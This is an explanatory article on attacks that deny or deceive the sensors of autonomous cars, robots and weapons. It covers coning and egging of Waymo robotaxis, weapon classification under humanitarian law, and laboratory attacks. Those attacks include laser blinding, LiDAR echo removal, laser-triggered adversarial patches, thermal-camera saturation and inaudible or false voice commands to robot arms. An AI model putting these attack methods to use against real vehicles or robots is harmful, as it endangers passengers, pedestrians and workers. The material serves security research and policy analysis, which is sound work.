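# Attacks that disable the sensors of autonomous systems, and the gap between how a weapon is classified and how it behaves

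## How autonomous systems sense and decide, and how weapons are classified

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task by acting on its own sensor readings, without a person steering each step. Driverless cars, many drones and some weapons work this way. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Anyone who can cover a sensor, dazzle it or put something misleading in front of it can change what an autonomous system does, often with cheap materials and no knowledge of the software.

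Governments and lawyers classify weapons with labels such as "lethal", "non-lethal" or "anti-sensor", and the people and things a weapon might hit with labels such as "combatant" or "civilian object". Much of the law of war depends on these labels, but a machine cannot measure any of them. Its sensors measure temperatures, distances, shapes and radio echoes, and its designers have to choose some combination of these to stand for each label. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In November 2026, as A News reported, they extended the work of the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) through 2027 and 2028, without settling whether the result will be legally binding.

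### From a camera to an action

When a person stands twenty metres ahead of a vehicle with a camera, the camera's image sensor turns the incoming light into a grid of brightness and colour values many times a second. A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each region of the grid that resembles something in its training data. For each box, the software computes a score between 0 and 1 for every label it has, such as 0.83 for "person", 0.09 for "cyclist" and close to 0 for the rest. This confidence score reflects how well the pixels match learned patterns. It equals the actual chance that a person is there only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them. If the score clears a set threshold, the software passes the box to the rest of the system. Otherwise it drops the box, and later steps proceed as if no person were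 in the road.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, describes the later steps. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object, prediction extrapolates its path, planning picks a manoeuvre, and control turns the manoeuvre into braking or steering. In a weapon, the chain starts in much the same way but ends in the use of force. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, reduces this chain to sensor, analysis and force. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a target profile, which is the set of readings it treats as a target.

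The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose the score is a true probability *p* that the label is right. Let *F* be the harm of acting when the label is wrong, and *M* the harm of failing to act when it is right. Acting is better when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake at any score above 0.01. If striking the wrong person is 99 times as bad as letting a target go, a weapon should fire only above 0.99. These numbers are invented, and a car with so low a threshold would stop too often to be practical, but the car's threshold should still be lower than the weapon's. An attack that lowers scores therefore endangers the pedestrian in front of the car and tends to keep the weapon from firing. An attack that raises scores makes the car stop and the weapon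 fire.

Sensors differ in what they measure and in what a cover removes:

- A camera records visible light, and with its lens covered it loses shape, colour and written signs all at once.
- A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit according to their temperature, and behind an opaque cover it registers the cover's temperature in place of the warm body or engine beyond.
- A LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, which loses everything beyond a cover that blocks the pulses.
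- A radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves, and it loses those echoes behind metal, though thin cloth or plastic makes little difference to it.

Most driverless vehicles therefore carry several kinds of sensor and combine the readings into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether an attack on one sensor does harm depends largely on whether the false reading dominates the combined estimate. In their example, an attacker injects false points into a LiDAR, so that the software detects a vehicle that does not exist. A phantom within about five metres would cause hard braking, but it is difficult to produce against modern sensors and detectors. A moving phantom at middle distance is more feasible and can also cause hard braking, because tracking sustains it from frame to frame and prediction extends its path into the car's own.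 The steps between sensor and brake can thus filter out an error or make it worse, so a laboratory result showing only that the detector failed does not establish whether the attack would cause harm.

### Denial, deception and fallback

Sensor denial deprives a sensor of information, as mud on a lens or a blinding lamp does. Sensor deception leaves the sensor working but makes it, or the software behind it, report something false, as a forged satellite signal does to a navigation receiver. Some attacks do both. Zhang and colleagues include attacks in which strong light distorts a camera's estimate of depth, so the same lamp removes some information and falsifies the rest.

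Software can detect denial more easily than deception. It can easily test for an all-black image, but a plausible image of something that is not there will pass the same test, and only a contradiction from another sensor is likely to expose it. Designers give most autonomous machines a fallback behaviour for when sensors fail or disagree, such as stopping, returning or continuing. The fallback responds only to faults that the software registers, so a good deception does not trigger it as denial usually does.

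The harm from a denied sensor then depends on the system's fallback, which can be to do nothing or to use force. A driverless car usually slows down and stops, as blinded robotaxis do. Stopping in the wrong place can still hurt someone, but it reduces the car's kinetic energy. A weapon may hold fire, circle, return, destroy itself or carry on. Some anti-radiation missiles, which home on the emissions of enemy radars, carry on if the radar's operators switch it off to deny them a signal. They fly to the radar's last recorded position and explode there, though they are no longer checking that spot.

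The United States Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted two changes from the 2012 version. The new text added the limit on area, and it requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, whereas the military previously had to "ensure" it.

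Neither version of that rule does much about deception. A weapon that has accepted a decoy as its target can finish the engagement on time and inside the permitted area, so nothing triggers the fallback. The department's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and the 2023 text calls for AI-equipped weapons that withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. But that is a standard for design and testing, and it does not settle what a weapon should do when it fails to withstand an attack.

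The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, treats a weapon's fallback behaviour as a legal matter. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must understand how the weapon reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures before activating it. The ICRC compares it to a guided bomb, whose user must know whether it steers by satellite or by laser to judge how false signals or smoke will affect it. A commander who cannot anticipate the weapon's effects is close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing", and the attack is indiscriminate. On this view, whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the weapon's fallback behaviour.

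### Four bases for classifying a weapon

One can classify a weapon by what its makers designed it for, what its user intends, how the user employs it, or what it does. These criteria can put the same weapon under different labels, even when each describes it accurately. Rubber bullets, for example, are designed to hurt and disperse people without killing them, so by design they are "less lethal". An officer who fires one may intend only that, or may intend to maim. The officer may hit someone's legs from a distance or their head from close by, and soldiers could use rubber bullets as part of a lethal attack, to drive people out of cover and into live fire. In practice, rubber bullets have killed and blinded people.

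Design, intention, manner of use and effects are each useful for classifying a weapon, but each has limits. A government can examine a weapon's design before buying it, but the manufacturer helps write the description. Intention is hard to prove and changes with the user. The manner of use can be learned only case by case, and effects become clear only after the weapon has been fired often enough for them to be counted.

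Legal and policy texts draw on all four, sometimes within a single document. The CCW defines an anti-personnel mine by design, as one meant to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The American directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intention, as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The ban on indiscriminate attacks concerns use, and the ICRC distinguishes it from the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The definition of an autonomous weapon concerns behaviour, and the GGE's agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons mostly does too.

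A pressure mine fits the behavioural definition because it has a sensor and a trigger and nobody approves the explosion. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the American directive uses nearly the same definition but excludes mines by name. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, respond to such mismatches by giving up on a single definition. They propose a neutral base definition, covering both lethal and less-lethal weapons, to which people add terms for the purpose at hand. They warn against an older British definition, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any system could meet that requirement, so the Ministry of Defence could state that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also treats the lack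 of an agreed meaning as a gap in policy, but favours updating the American definitions over replacing them.

A weapon's classification can also determine how closely officials review it. Under the American directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", which could well include a device that disables sensors. The exemption depends on the type of force and the target, regardless of what the target does to people around it once its sensors are disabled.

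### The legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. For wars between states, the definitions below come from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I.

- Distinction (Article 48) is the duty to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, at all times. Attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and at military objectives.
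- A combatant (Article 43) is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical personnel and chaplains. Combatants have the right to fight, and the enemy may in general attack them whether or not they are fighting at that moment.
- A civilian (Article 50) is a person who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain allied groups such as organised resistance movements, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities.
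- A person is hors de combat (Article 41) who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenceless through unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. Nobody may attack such a person, provided that he or she commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.
- A military objective (Article 52) is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. All other objects are civilian.
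- Legal review (Article 36) is a state's examination of whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It takes place while the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, and so before an enemy has had a chance to interfere with its sensors.

Several of these statuses can change within seconds. A soldier who collapses is no longer a lawful target, and a hotel stops being a military objective when the troops billeted there move out. The terms also do not apply equally in every kind of war. The ICRC's online casebook explains that the law on conflicts within a state does not explicitly refer to combatants, mainly because governments do not want to grant anyone a right to fight them.

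### Categories and proxies

A machine applies such a category through a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something it cannot observe. Existing weapons use weight, heat shape, acoustic signature and radar profile, according to Article 36 (2019). An anti-personnel mine, for example, is meant for soldiers, but a typical one is triggered by anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, including a child or a sheep. Fewer things can trigger an anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms, but it still cannot distinguish an army lorry from a bus. A better spring would not help, because the spring already measures weight correctly, and the error comes from using weight to identify a target. A weapon with a camera would use richer proxies, such as contours and gestures, but these would also be imperfect substitutes for the category.

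People disagree about how far engineering can close this gap. Participants at a workshop reported on by SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that some rules demand contextual judgements that nobody can translate into technical indicators. States nonetheless seem to agree that the law permits some reliance on autonomous functions to support those judgements. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, where the proxy is most dependable. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, but a utility truck that soldiers have taken over looks just like one full of fleeing civilians.

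The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when the category is applied. The ICRC holds that commanders must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target (Article 57) applies to the particular person or object selected, which nobody has yet identified at activation, so commanders cannot fully meet the duty then. If Sari is right, part of the check takes place inside the machine, using live sensor readings, when an opponent has most reason to tamper with them. The machine applies the category through a proxy that its sensors measure, so an opponent who controls the readings can change how the category is applied.

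## Traffic cones, eggs and robotaxis

In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel urged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, and to Cruise, a spin-off of General Motors. A car with a cone on its bonnet stayed where it was until someone removed the cone or restarted the system, according to Electrek's *How an orange cone has become the symbol of opposition*. The group called the campaign "Week of Cone" and ran it before the California Public Utilities Commission voted on whether both companies could expand their services in the city.

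*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the group as saying that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, add to traffic and are "a surveillance nightmare". The group asked supporters to pick only empty cars. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, also complained that robotaxis had run over fire hoses and driven into active fire scenes. Her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022.

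Cruise replied that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing its cars disrupted free rides for night workers and could cause congestion. The congestion point is fair, since a car stranded in a traffic lane blocks traffic, which is what the protesters accused robotaxis of doing. Waymo called the conings vandalism and said it would report people who interfered with its cars to the police. NorCal Public Media reported that both companies also said their cars were far safer than human drivers. Many residents wanted to ride in them, and Taylor cites a waiting list of more than 80,000 people for Waymo's trial service. The commission approved the expansion on 10 August. Cruise said soon afterwards that conings had declined, though neither company published a count.

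### Why a cone stops a car

Safe Street Rebel discovered by accident that a traffic cone can disable a robotaxi. Schneier (2023), in *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, quotes an account in which a few of the activists noticed a robotaxi that seemed disabled and had a cone on its bonnet. They tried the same thing on other cars and it worked. They suspected that the cone partly blocked the LiDAR on the roof, which would make coning a case of sensor denial. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, instead says that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. On that account, the sensors detect the cone correctly but the software draws a false conclusion about the road, which is closer to deception.

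A cone 30 centimetres wide, placed 1.5 metres from a sensor, blocks only about 11 degrees of the sensor's view, and robotaxis carry several sensors whose views overlap. But the blocked area is straight ahead, where the car is about to go, so a rule against driving with any part of the forward view blocked would be enough to keep the car parked.

The evidence is better that cones on the road can stop these cars without touching them. In Arizona in 2021, a lane closed off with cones left a Waymo stuck and blocking the road, according to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* (2021). Westword, a Denver paper, described another that got stuck on Colfax Avenue in August 2026 amid cones and lane closures. Nobody had attacked either car or covered its sensors. But these cases are weak evidence about a cone on the bonnet, which sits within arm's length of the windscreen,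 moves with the car and looks nothing like roadworks.

Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, suggested a simpler explanation in a comment under Schneier's post: companies design early robotaxis to be "ultra cautious" and to stop if anything is wrong. If so, the software need not recognise the cone, and a stuffed toy might work just as well. Research at the University of California, Irvine, lends some support to this explanation. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student there, told NPR, in a report that NorCal Public Media carried, that ordinary objects near the road can make driving software stop abruptly or swerve, partly because its programmers made it overly conservative. He studied open-source software, not Waymo's or Cruise's.

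Neither company confirmed any of these explanations. Waymo said that the protesters misunderstood how its cars work but didn't explain what stops them, and Cruise commented only on the effect on its fleet. A test could settle the matter by comparing a cone with a plain box of the same size, first on the bonnet and then on the road ahead, but nobody seems to have published one on these cars. Templeton's account fits the evidence best, because it explains the effect of a cone in an odd place without assuming that the cone blinds the car.

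### The Denver eggings

Waymo began offering driverless rides in Denver in September 2026. Within weeks, a man was stopping his car in front of Waymo's vehicles, setting traffic cones around them and throwing eggs at them, sometimes from his seat. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* cites a police report obtained by the local news site Denverite, and quotes a Waymo investigator who counted "approximately 30 recorded incidents". Waymo sought criminal charges in seven of them.

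The cones probably mattered less here than in San Francisco, since the Corolla was already in the way. But they let the man leave. Jalopnik reports that he occasionally drove off while the taxi was still boxed in.

At least one of the cars had a passenger, Jeff Hunley, who was on his way to the Union Station neighbourhood. He filmed the attack on his phone. "I was more shocked than scared," he told the New York Times, according to Attack of the Fanboy. He felt safe inside the car and doubted that the man had noticed him. Safe Street Rebel's request to leave occupied cars alone evidently had no effect in Denver.

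The man's motive is unknown. The Corolla's registered owner leases cars to Lyft drivers, so Jalopnik supposes that he resents losing fares to Waymo. This is plausible but rests on the registration alone. Fear for jobs has played a part elsewhere. The Independent reported in 2018 that residents of Chandler, Arizona, who harassed Waymo's test vehicles worried about both work and road safety, and that one man had blocked a Waymo by standing in front of it. *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (The Truth About Cars, 2021) recounts from police files that other people in the Phoenix area threw eggs.

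A crowd in San Francisco destroyed an empty Waymo in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear whether celebrations had got out of hand or the crowd resented robotaxis. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more during demonstrations against immigration raids in June 2025, though Fortune (2025) noted that the cars may just have been in the wrong place. Arson would wreck any car and needs no knowledge of how a robotaxi works, whereas placing a cone exploits the car's own safety behaviour.

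### How a safe stop becomes a weakness

When something is wrong, a robotaxi's fallback behaviour is usually to stop. Consider what that offers to someone who wants to disrupt the service.

If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the earlier example, a car should brake at a 1 per cent chance of a real hazard. A prankster can therefore stop the car with an unconvincing obstacle, as long as the software cannot rule out a hazard with 99 per cent confidence.

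The trick is also repeatable. One human driver may steer around a cone that stops another, but a fleet runs much the same software in every car, so whatever stops one robotaxi will probably stop any of the others.

Getting the car moving again then takes much more effort than stopping it did. A human driver would get out and move the cone, but an empty car has nobody to do that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protester needs ten seconds to place a cone and the company needs twenty minutes to get someone to the car. The company loses two minutes for every second the protester spends, and the real ratio is surely lopsided too. A more cautious fallback makes this worse, because the car stops on weaker evidence and needs stronger evidence before it sets off again.

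A well-designed robotaxi will be easy to stop as long as hitting someone is far worse than standing still, so companies have little room to make their cars less cautious. Suppose pranks make a needless stop ten times as bad, because each one now strands a passenger and blocks a street. Hitting someone is then only about ten times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold for stopping rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. The car should still stop for a cone that is 90 per cent likely to be a prank.

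A stopped robotaxi can cause problems for strangers. After a gunman opened fire in downtown Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked the street and the ambulance driver had to find another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and that officials did not think it had significantly hindered the response. Nobody had tampered with that car, but someone who strands a robotaxi on purpose runs the same risk of blocking an ambulance and cannot know when one will come.

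Better perception could eventually deal with a cone on the bonnet, but it will not help when the obstacle is a person. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes how two men in San Francisco held a Waymo in place by standing in front of it while they pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The software was right not to drive at them. A human driver might have reversed, shouted or edged forward, and the men could not have been sure what to expect. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car Is A Reminder*, on a similar case in January 2026, argues that the social side of driving matters a great deal to a self-driving car, although engineers tend to concentrate on the mechanics.

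In 2023, a reader of Schneier's blog predicted that robbers would learn to stop robotaxis with something as trivial as a dustbin. Another replied that the car could call the police and send them pictures of the culprits. The Denver police have photographs, video and the Corolla's registration, but by early December they still had not publicly named the man.

### Driving through the cones

Robotaxis also make the opposite mistake. In late May 2026, Waymo suspended its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places while it re-examined how its cars handle construction zones. SFist (2026) traced the decision to a ride in which, by the passenger's account, the car drove through an active freeway work zone and drew a police response. This was probably the ride Elliot Slade described to Johns (2026) in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction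 zone*. Slade said his Waymo came to a construction zone on Highway 101 and first tried to merge into other lanes. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said. The car then drove through the cones and sped up.

By December InsideEVs was also reporting that Waymo had pulled its robotaxis off all American highways after a ban in California. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reports that in September a Waymo in Denver drove through a pedestrian-only farmers market as vendors were setting up, and that days later one tried to drive through a construction zone near Sloan's Lake. That same autumn, one man was boxing in cars from the Denver fleet with traffic cones.

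This shows that Waymo's cars do not simply obey cones. Making the software more cautious would, on its own, keep more cars out of construction zones but leave more of them stuck in the street. Reducing both errors requires distinguishing roadworks from a stray cone more reliably, for example by checking whether the cones form a line and whether there are signs and workers nearby. Waymo told KUNC that it reviews each event for ways to improve how its cars "recognize and respond to" construction zones and temporary closures.

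A car that stops unnecessarily is a nuisance and occasionally a danger, but one that accelerates into a work zone can kill the workers. Waymo therefore has good reason to err towards stopping while its software improves, even though this will help pranksters.

### Technical defences and their price

A washer jet or a small wiper can clear rain and dust from a sensor's window, and perhaps egg if it acts before the egg dries. It cannot remove a traffic cone, and it does nothing against the light beams and printed patterns that researchers have used against car sensors in laboratories. Each nozzle is also another part that someone has to refill and repair.

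Software can detect many blockages by checking which parts of the sensor data stay the same as the car moves. The street moves across the camera's view, while a smear on the lens stays in the same spot. A blocked LiDAR keeps returning points at the same short distance, and a neighbouring sensor may still detect what lies behind the obstruction. This protects pedestrians because the car no longer treats a covered view as an empty road. But the car usually responds to a blocked sensor by stopping, so people who use cones to disrupt the service can still succeed.

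To keep going, the car needs enough working sensors to creep to the kerb, and its makers have to show that it can do so safely with part of its view missing. That means more hardware on every vehicle and a lot of testing. Even then it may be wrong to move, because a cone on a bonnet is, as another of Schneier's readers pointed out, an unsecured load that could fall into traffic.

Companies also use remote staff. Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, reported that workers in the Philippines give guidance to Waymos that cannot work out what to do. A person looking at the camera feed can usually tell a prank from roadworks at a glance, so remote guidance is the most promising defence against a cone in the road. Somebody still has to go to the car to remove a cone from the bonnet. The company has to pay for the staff and for a data link secured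 against intruders, and if protesters stop twenty cars at once, some of the cars will have to wait. A crew sent to help may also be unable to reach the car. In the Arizona case of 2021, roadside assistance set out within minutes, but the Waymo repeatedly drove away from it.

### Damage, crime and civil claims

The law has so far been of little use to Waymo in Denver, where Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert decided that criminal charges were not appropriate for the eggings and called them a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the district attorney, told the Denver Post. The cars returned to service after the egg was washed off.

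Waymo responds that cleaning costs money, but published accounts disagree about how much. Jalopnik and Attack of the Fanboy, which follows the New York Times, put the cost at about $2,000 so far. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, cites a Denver Post figure of "up to $2,000" to clean the egged cars. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, gives $800 per incident, rising to $2,000 with labour and lost time.

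Over 30 incidents, the per-vehicle figures would add up to between $24,000 and $60,000, while a total of $2,000 would be about $67 an incident. That is very little for professional cleaning, so the total may cover only some of the cars. Spread over the seven incidents that Waymo reported, it would be about $286 each. The total of about $2,000 is better supported because it comes through the two newspapers closest to the case, but the wording attributed to the Denver Post is imprecise enough to leave some doubt.

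The amount matters because the law often grades property crimes by their cost. Jason Dunn, a former United States Attorney for Colorado, argued that Waymo's losses probably meet the threshold for criminal mischief, according to Head Topics. Prosecutors would have to prove that the man knowingly damaged someone else's property, and the cost of restoring it would be part of their evidence. In Dunn's view, a car that needs professional cleaning before it can carry passengers is damaged, even if nothing on it is broken.

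After the case drew attention, the district attorney's office softened its position. Jablow said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney on a way to stop the man. When Stumpf wrote on 3 December, officials had not charged him and were still examining whether he had committed a crime.

San Francisco's prosecutors have been more willing to act. In August 2025 they charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymos, three of them for damage above $400, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*. They allege that he dived onto one car's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, and that he damaged tyres, a mirror and a roof sensor on other cars. Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) adds that he caved in a windscreen by jumping on it while a passenger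 sat inside. Because the case involves alleged physical damage, it does little to settle whether putting a cone on a car without damaging it is a crime.

Property offences fit coning badly because the main loss is time. Prosecutors could instead charge offences such as obstruction or tampering, which do not depend on a repair bill. They could also consider a charge for detaining the passenger, since knowingly detaining a person is a crime in much of the United States. But if Hunley is right that the man never noticed him, it would be hard to prove that the man knew he was detaining anyone.

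A civil claim is easier to establish. Under American common law, an owner can generally sue someone who deliberately interferes with a movable possession if the interference harms it or deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time. Waymo would first need to identify the man, and a $2,000 judgment would hardly cover its legal fees. The company might still sue because the court could also order him to stay away from its cars.

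Colorado's legislators are more concerned with what the cars do. State Representative Chad Clifford told KUNC that he wants a clear way to issue a traffic ticket when nobody is behind the wheel, and his colleague Jenny Willford is drafting a bill to let the state enforce safety rules on autonomous vehicles.

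## Covering, dazzling and deceiving sensors in the laboratory

Paint may be the simplest way to disable a camera. An opaque coat on the lens keeps light from the image sensor. Researchers have written much more about lasers, printed patterns and forged signals. Zhang and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey into 34 kinds, none of which is a plain covering, probably because nobody doubts that covering a lens works.

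### What software can recover from a covered lens

Each pixel of a camera measures light. Let *x* be the light arriving from one point of the scene, *t* the share of it that a covering lets through, *s* the stray light that the covering scatters into the pixel, and *n* random noise. The pixel records

*y* = *tx* + *s* + *n*

With an opaque coat, *t* is zero and the scene term drops out of the equation. An empty road and a road with a child on it then produce the same readings, apart from noise, so no calculation on those readings can distinguish the two. Software can fill the gap with a guess based on neighbouring pixels or the last clear frame, and the result may look convincing, but it will not show a child who stepped off the kerb after that frame.

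If a little light gets through, software can recover part of the scene. When a pixel collects an average of *N* photons, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1 per cent of the signal. A film that passes one-hundredth of the light leaves 100 photons and a variation of 10, or 10 per cent. Software can brighten the picture a hundredfold, but this amplifies the noise equally, so it stays at 10 per cent of the signal.

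### Noticing that something covers the lens

A translucent film over a lens is harder to notice than a full coat of paint, which leaves a dark image without edges. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 120 and the wall behind it 100. A film that passes 30 per cent of the light and adds 75 units of stray light changes these values to 111 and 105. The average brightness falls only from 110 to 108, so a test for a dark image would miss the film. But the difference between coat and wall shrinks from 20 to 6, and a detector that depends on contrast may lose the pedestrian. Fog and low sun have much the same effect, so the software cannot treat every pale image as a fault.

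Small smears are also a problem because they can hide a person while the rest of the image stays sharp. A person 1.7 metres tall takes up about two degrees of a camera's view at 50 metres, and a smear of that size barely changes an average taken over the whole image. Software can check the image patch by patch, but a smeared patch has no edges, and neither does a patch of clear sky. Telling the two apart may take several seconds of driving.

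Designers also cannot make the alarm as sensitive as they like. Suppose, with invented figures, that something blocks the lens in one minute out of 10,000, and that the alarm goes off in 99 per cent of the blocked minutes and 1 per cent of the clear ones. Over a million minutes it will go off correctly 99 times and wrongly 9,999 times, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly about every 100 minutes. Designers therefore have to limit the alarm to marked or lasting changes, and a thin or small covering may never produce such a change.

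A partial covering can be more dangerous than a total one, because total blockage normally triggers the car's fallback behaviour, while a partly covered car may keep driving at full speed with worse sensor data.

### Dazzling cameras and confusing robots

Bright light removes information from an image by saturating the sensor's pixels. Once a pixel holds all the charge it can, more light does not change its reading, and that part of the image turns uniformly white. Military anti-sensor lasers rely on the same effect.

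An early laboratory study, *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* by Jonathan Petit and colleagues (2015), used cheap, widely available equipment to blind a commercial driver-assistance camera. The team also sent forged echoes to a LiDAR, which then reported objects that did not exist. They tested the sensors in isolation, so they did not measure how often the attacks would cause wrong driving decisions, and the hardware is now more than ten years old.

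Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, went further and measured whether a robot under attack could still do its job. They tested vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without separate steps for detection and planning. Their six camera attacks were:

- blinding the camera with a laser
- projecting a false image
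- adding coloured stripes with a laser
- adding coloured stripes with electromagnetic interference
- cutting up and misassembling the frames with electromagnetic interference
- blurring the image with ultrasound, which makes the camera's stabiliser correct for movement that never happened

Two more attacks used the robot's microphone. One masked the spoken instruction with noise that people cannot hear, and the other added a false command not to move.

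The team first simulated all eight attacks on four models, then repeated them on a real robotic arm that had to pick up and place blocks. Each model got ten attempts per attack. Without interference, the four models succeeded 5, 8, 10 and 10 times out of ten. Under the six camera attacks, they succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts. They never succeeded when the team blinded the camera or cut up its frames. The arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

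Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned, but their figures show that the simulation greatly understated the effect of a projected image on three of the four models. In simulation, these three still completed between 59 and 98 per cent of their tasks at the strongest setting, depending on the model and the type of task. On the real arm, they succeeded in two of 30 attempts. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but chance cannot explain a difference of this size. The physical projection may have been stronger than the simulated one, or the models may have been more fragile after retraining on one hour of demonstrations with the real arm.

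The microphone results varied more. Two models ignored the false command in nine out of ten attempts, while a third, OpenVLA-OFT, either obeyed it or failed in every attempt. Lu and colleagues attribute OpenVLA-OFT's result to a component that closely ties the model's vision to its instructions. A robot that follows instructions more faithfully may therefore be easier to hijack by voice.

### Erasing obstacles from LiDAR data

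A forged LiDAR echo can also hide a real object. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Yulong Cao and colleagues exploited two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. The sensor may keep only the strongest echo from each direction, and the software discards echoes from implausibly close range because they usually come from the sensor's housing or the car's body. A strong forged echo that seems to come from very close by therefore replaces the genuine one, and the software then discards it. This leaves the car with no data from that direction, so it may treat the space as empty.

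With the vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the team succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time in removing 90 per cent of an obstacle's points. This is deception because the sensor is working normally and the processing removes the obstacle, although the result resembles denial. A blockage check that looks for a dead or covered sensor could easily miss the attack.

An attacker can keep the laser on the sensor when the car moves at walking pace, but this becomes harder as the car speeds up. Zhang and colleagues point out that tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attack that hides an object has to work in frame after frame. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes echoes harder to forge. Researchers have already attacked some of these models, so the protection is only partial.

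### A printed pattern with a trigger

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a detector misread what is in front of it. The patch can be stuck to a road sign or carried on an umbrella. An ordinary patch affects every vulnerable car that passes, so people are likely to notice it and take it down.

*L-HAWK* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that stays harmless until someone aims a laser at a particular car's camera. The laser changes the image slightly, and the detector fails only when the image contains both the patch and that change. The team reported an average success rate of 91.9 per cent at 50 metres. An earlier triggered patch, which used sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, had achieved 59 per cent at 7 metres.

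The attacker still has to keep a beam on a small lens in a moving car, and Zhang and colleagues list aiming among the main weaknesses of laser attacks. A misread stop sign may also have no effect, because the car can still stop at the junction if its map records the sign.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras need no visible light, so they seem a natural backup for ordinary cameras in darkness, fog or glare. Zoox, Nuro and Waymo's trucking project have adopted them. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a hot object can corrupt the image inside the thermal camera, before it reaches any object detector.

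One weakness is how the camera converts up to 65,536 raw values into 256 shades of grey. If the temperatures in a scene span 20 degrees, each degree gets about 13 shades, and a person 5 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 64 shades. Adding a very hot object that stretches the span to 200 degrees leaves little more than one shade per degree, which reduces the difference to 6 shades. Real cameras use more sophisticated scaling, but the team showed that it behaves much like this simple version in scenes with widely varying temperatures.

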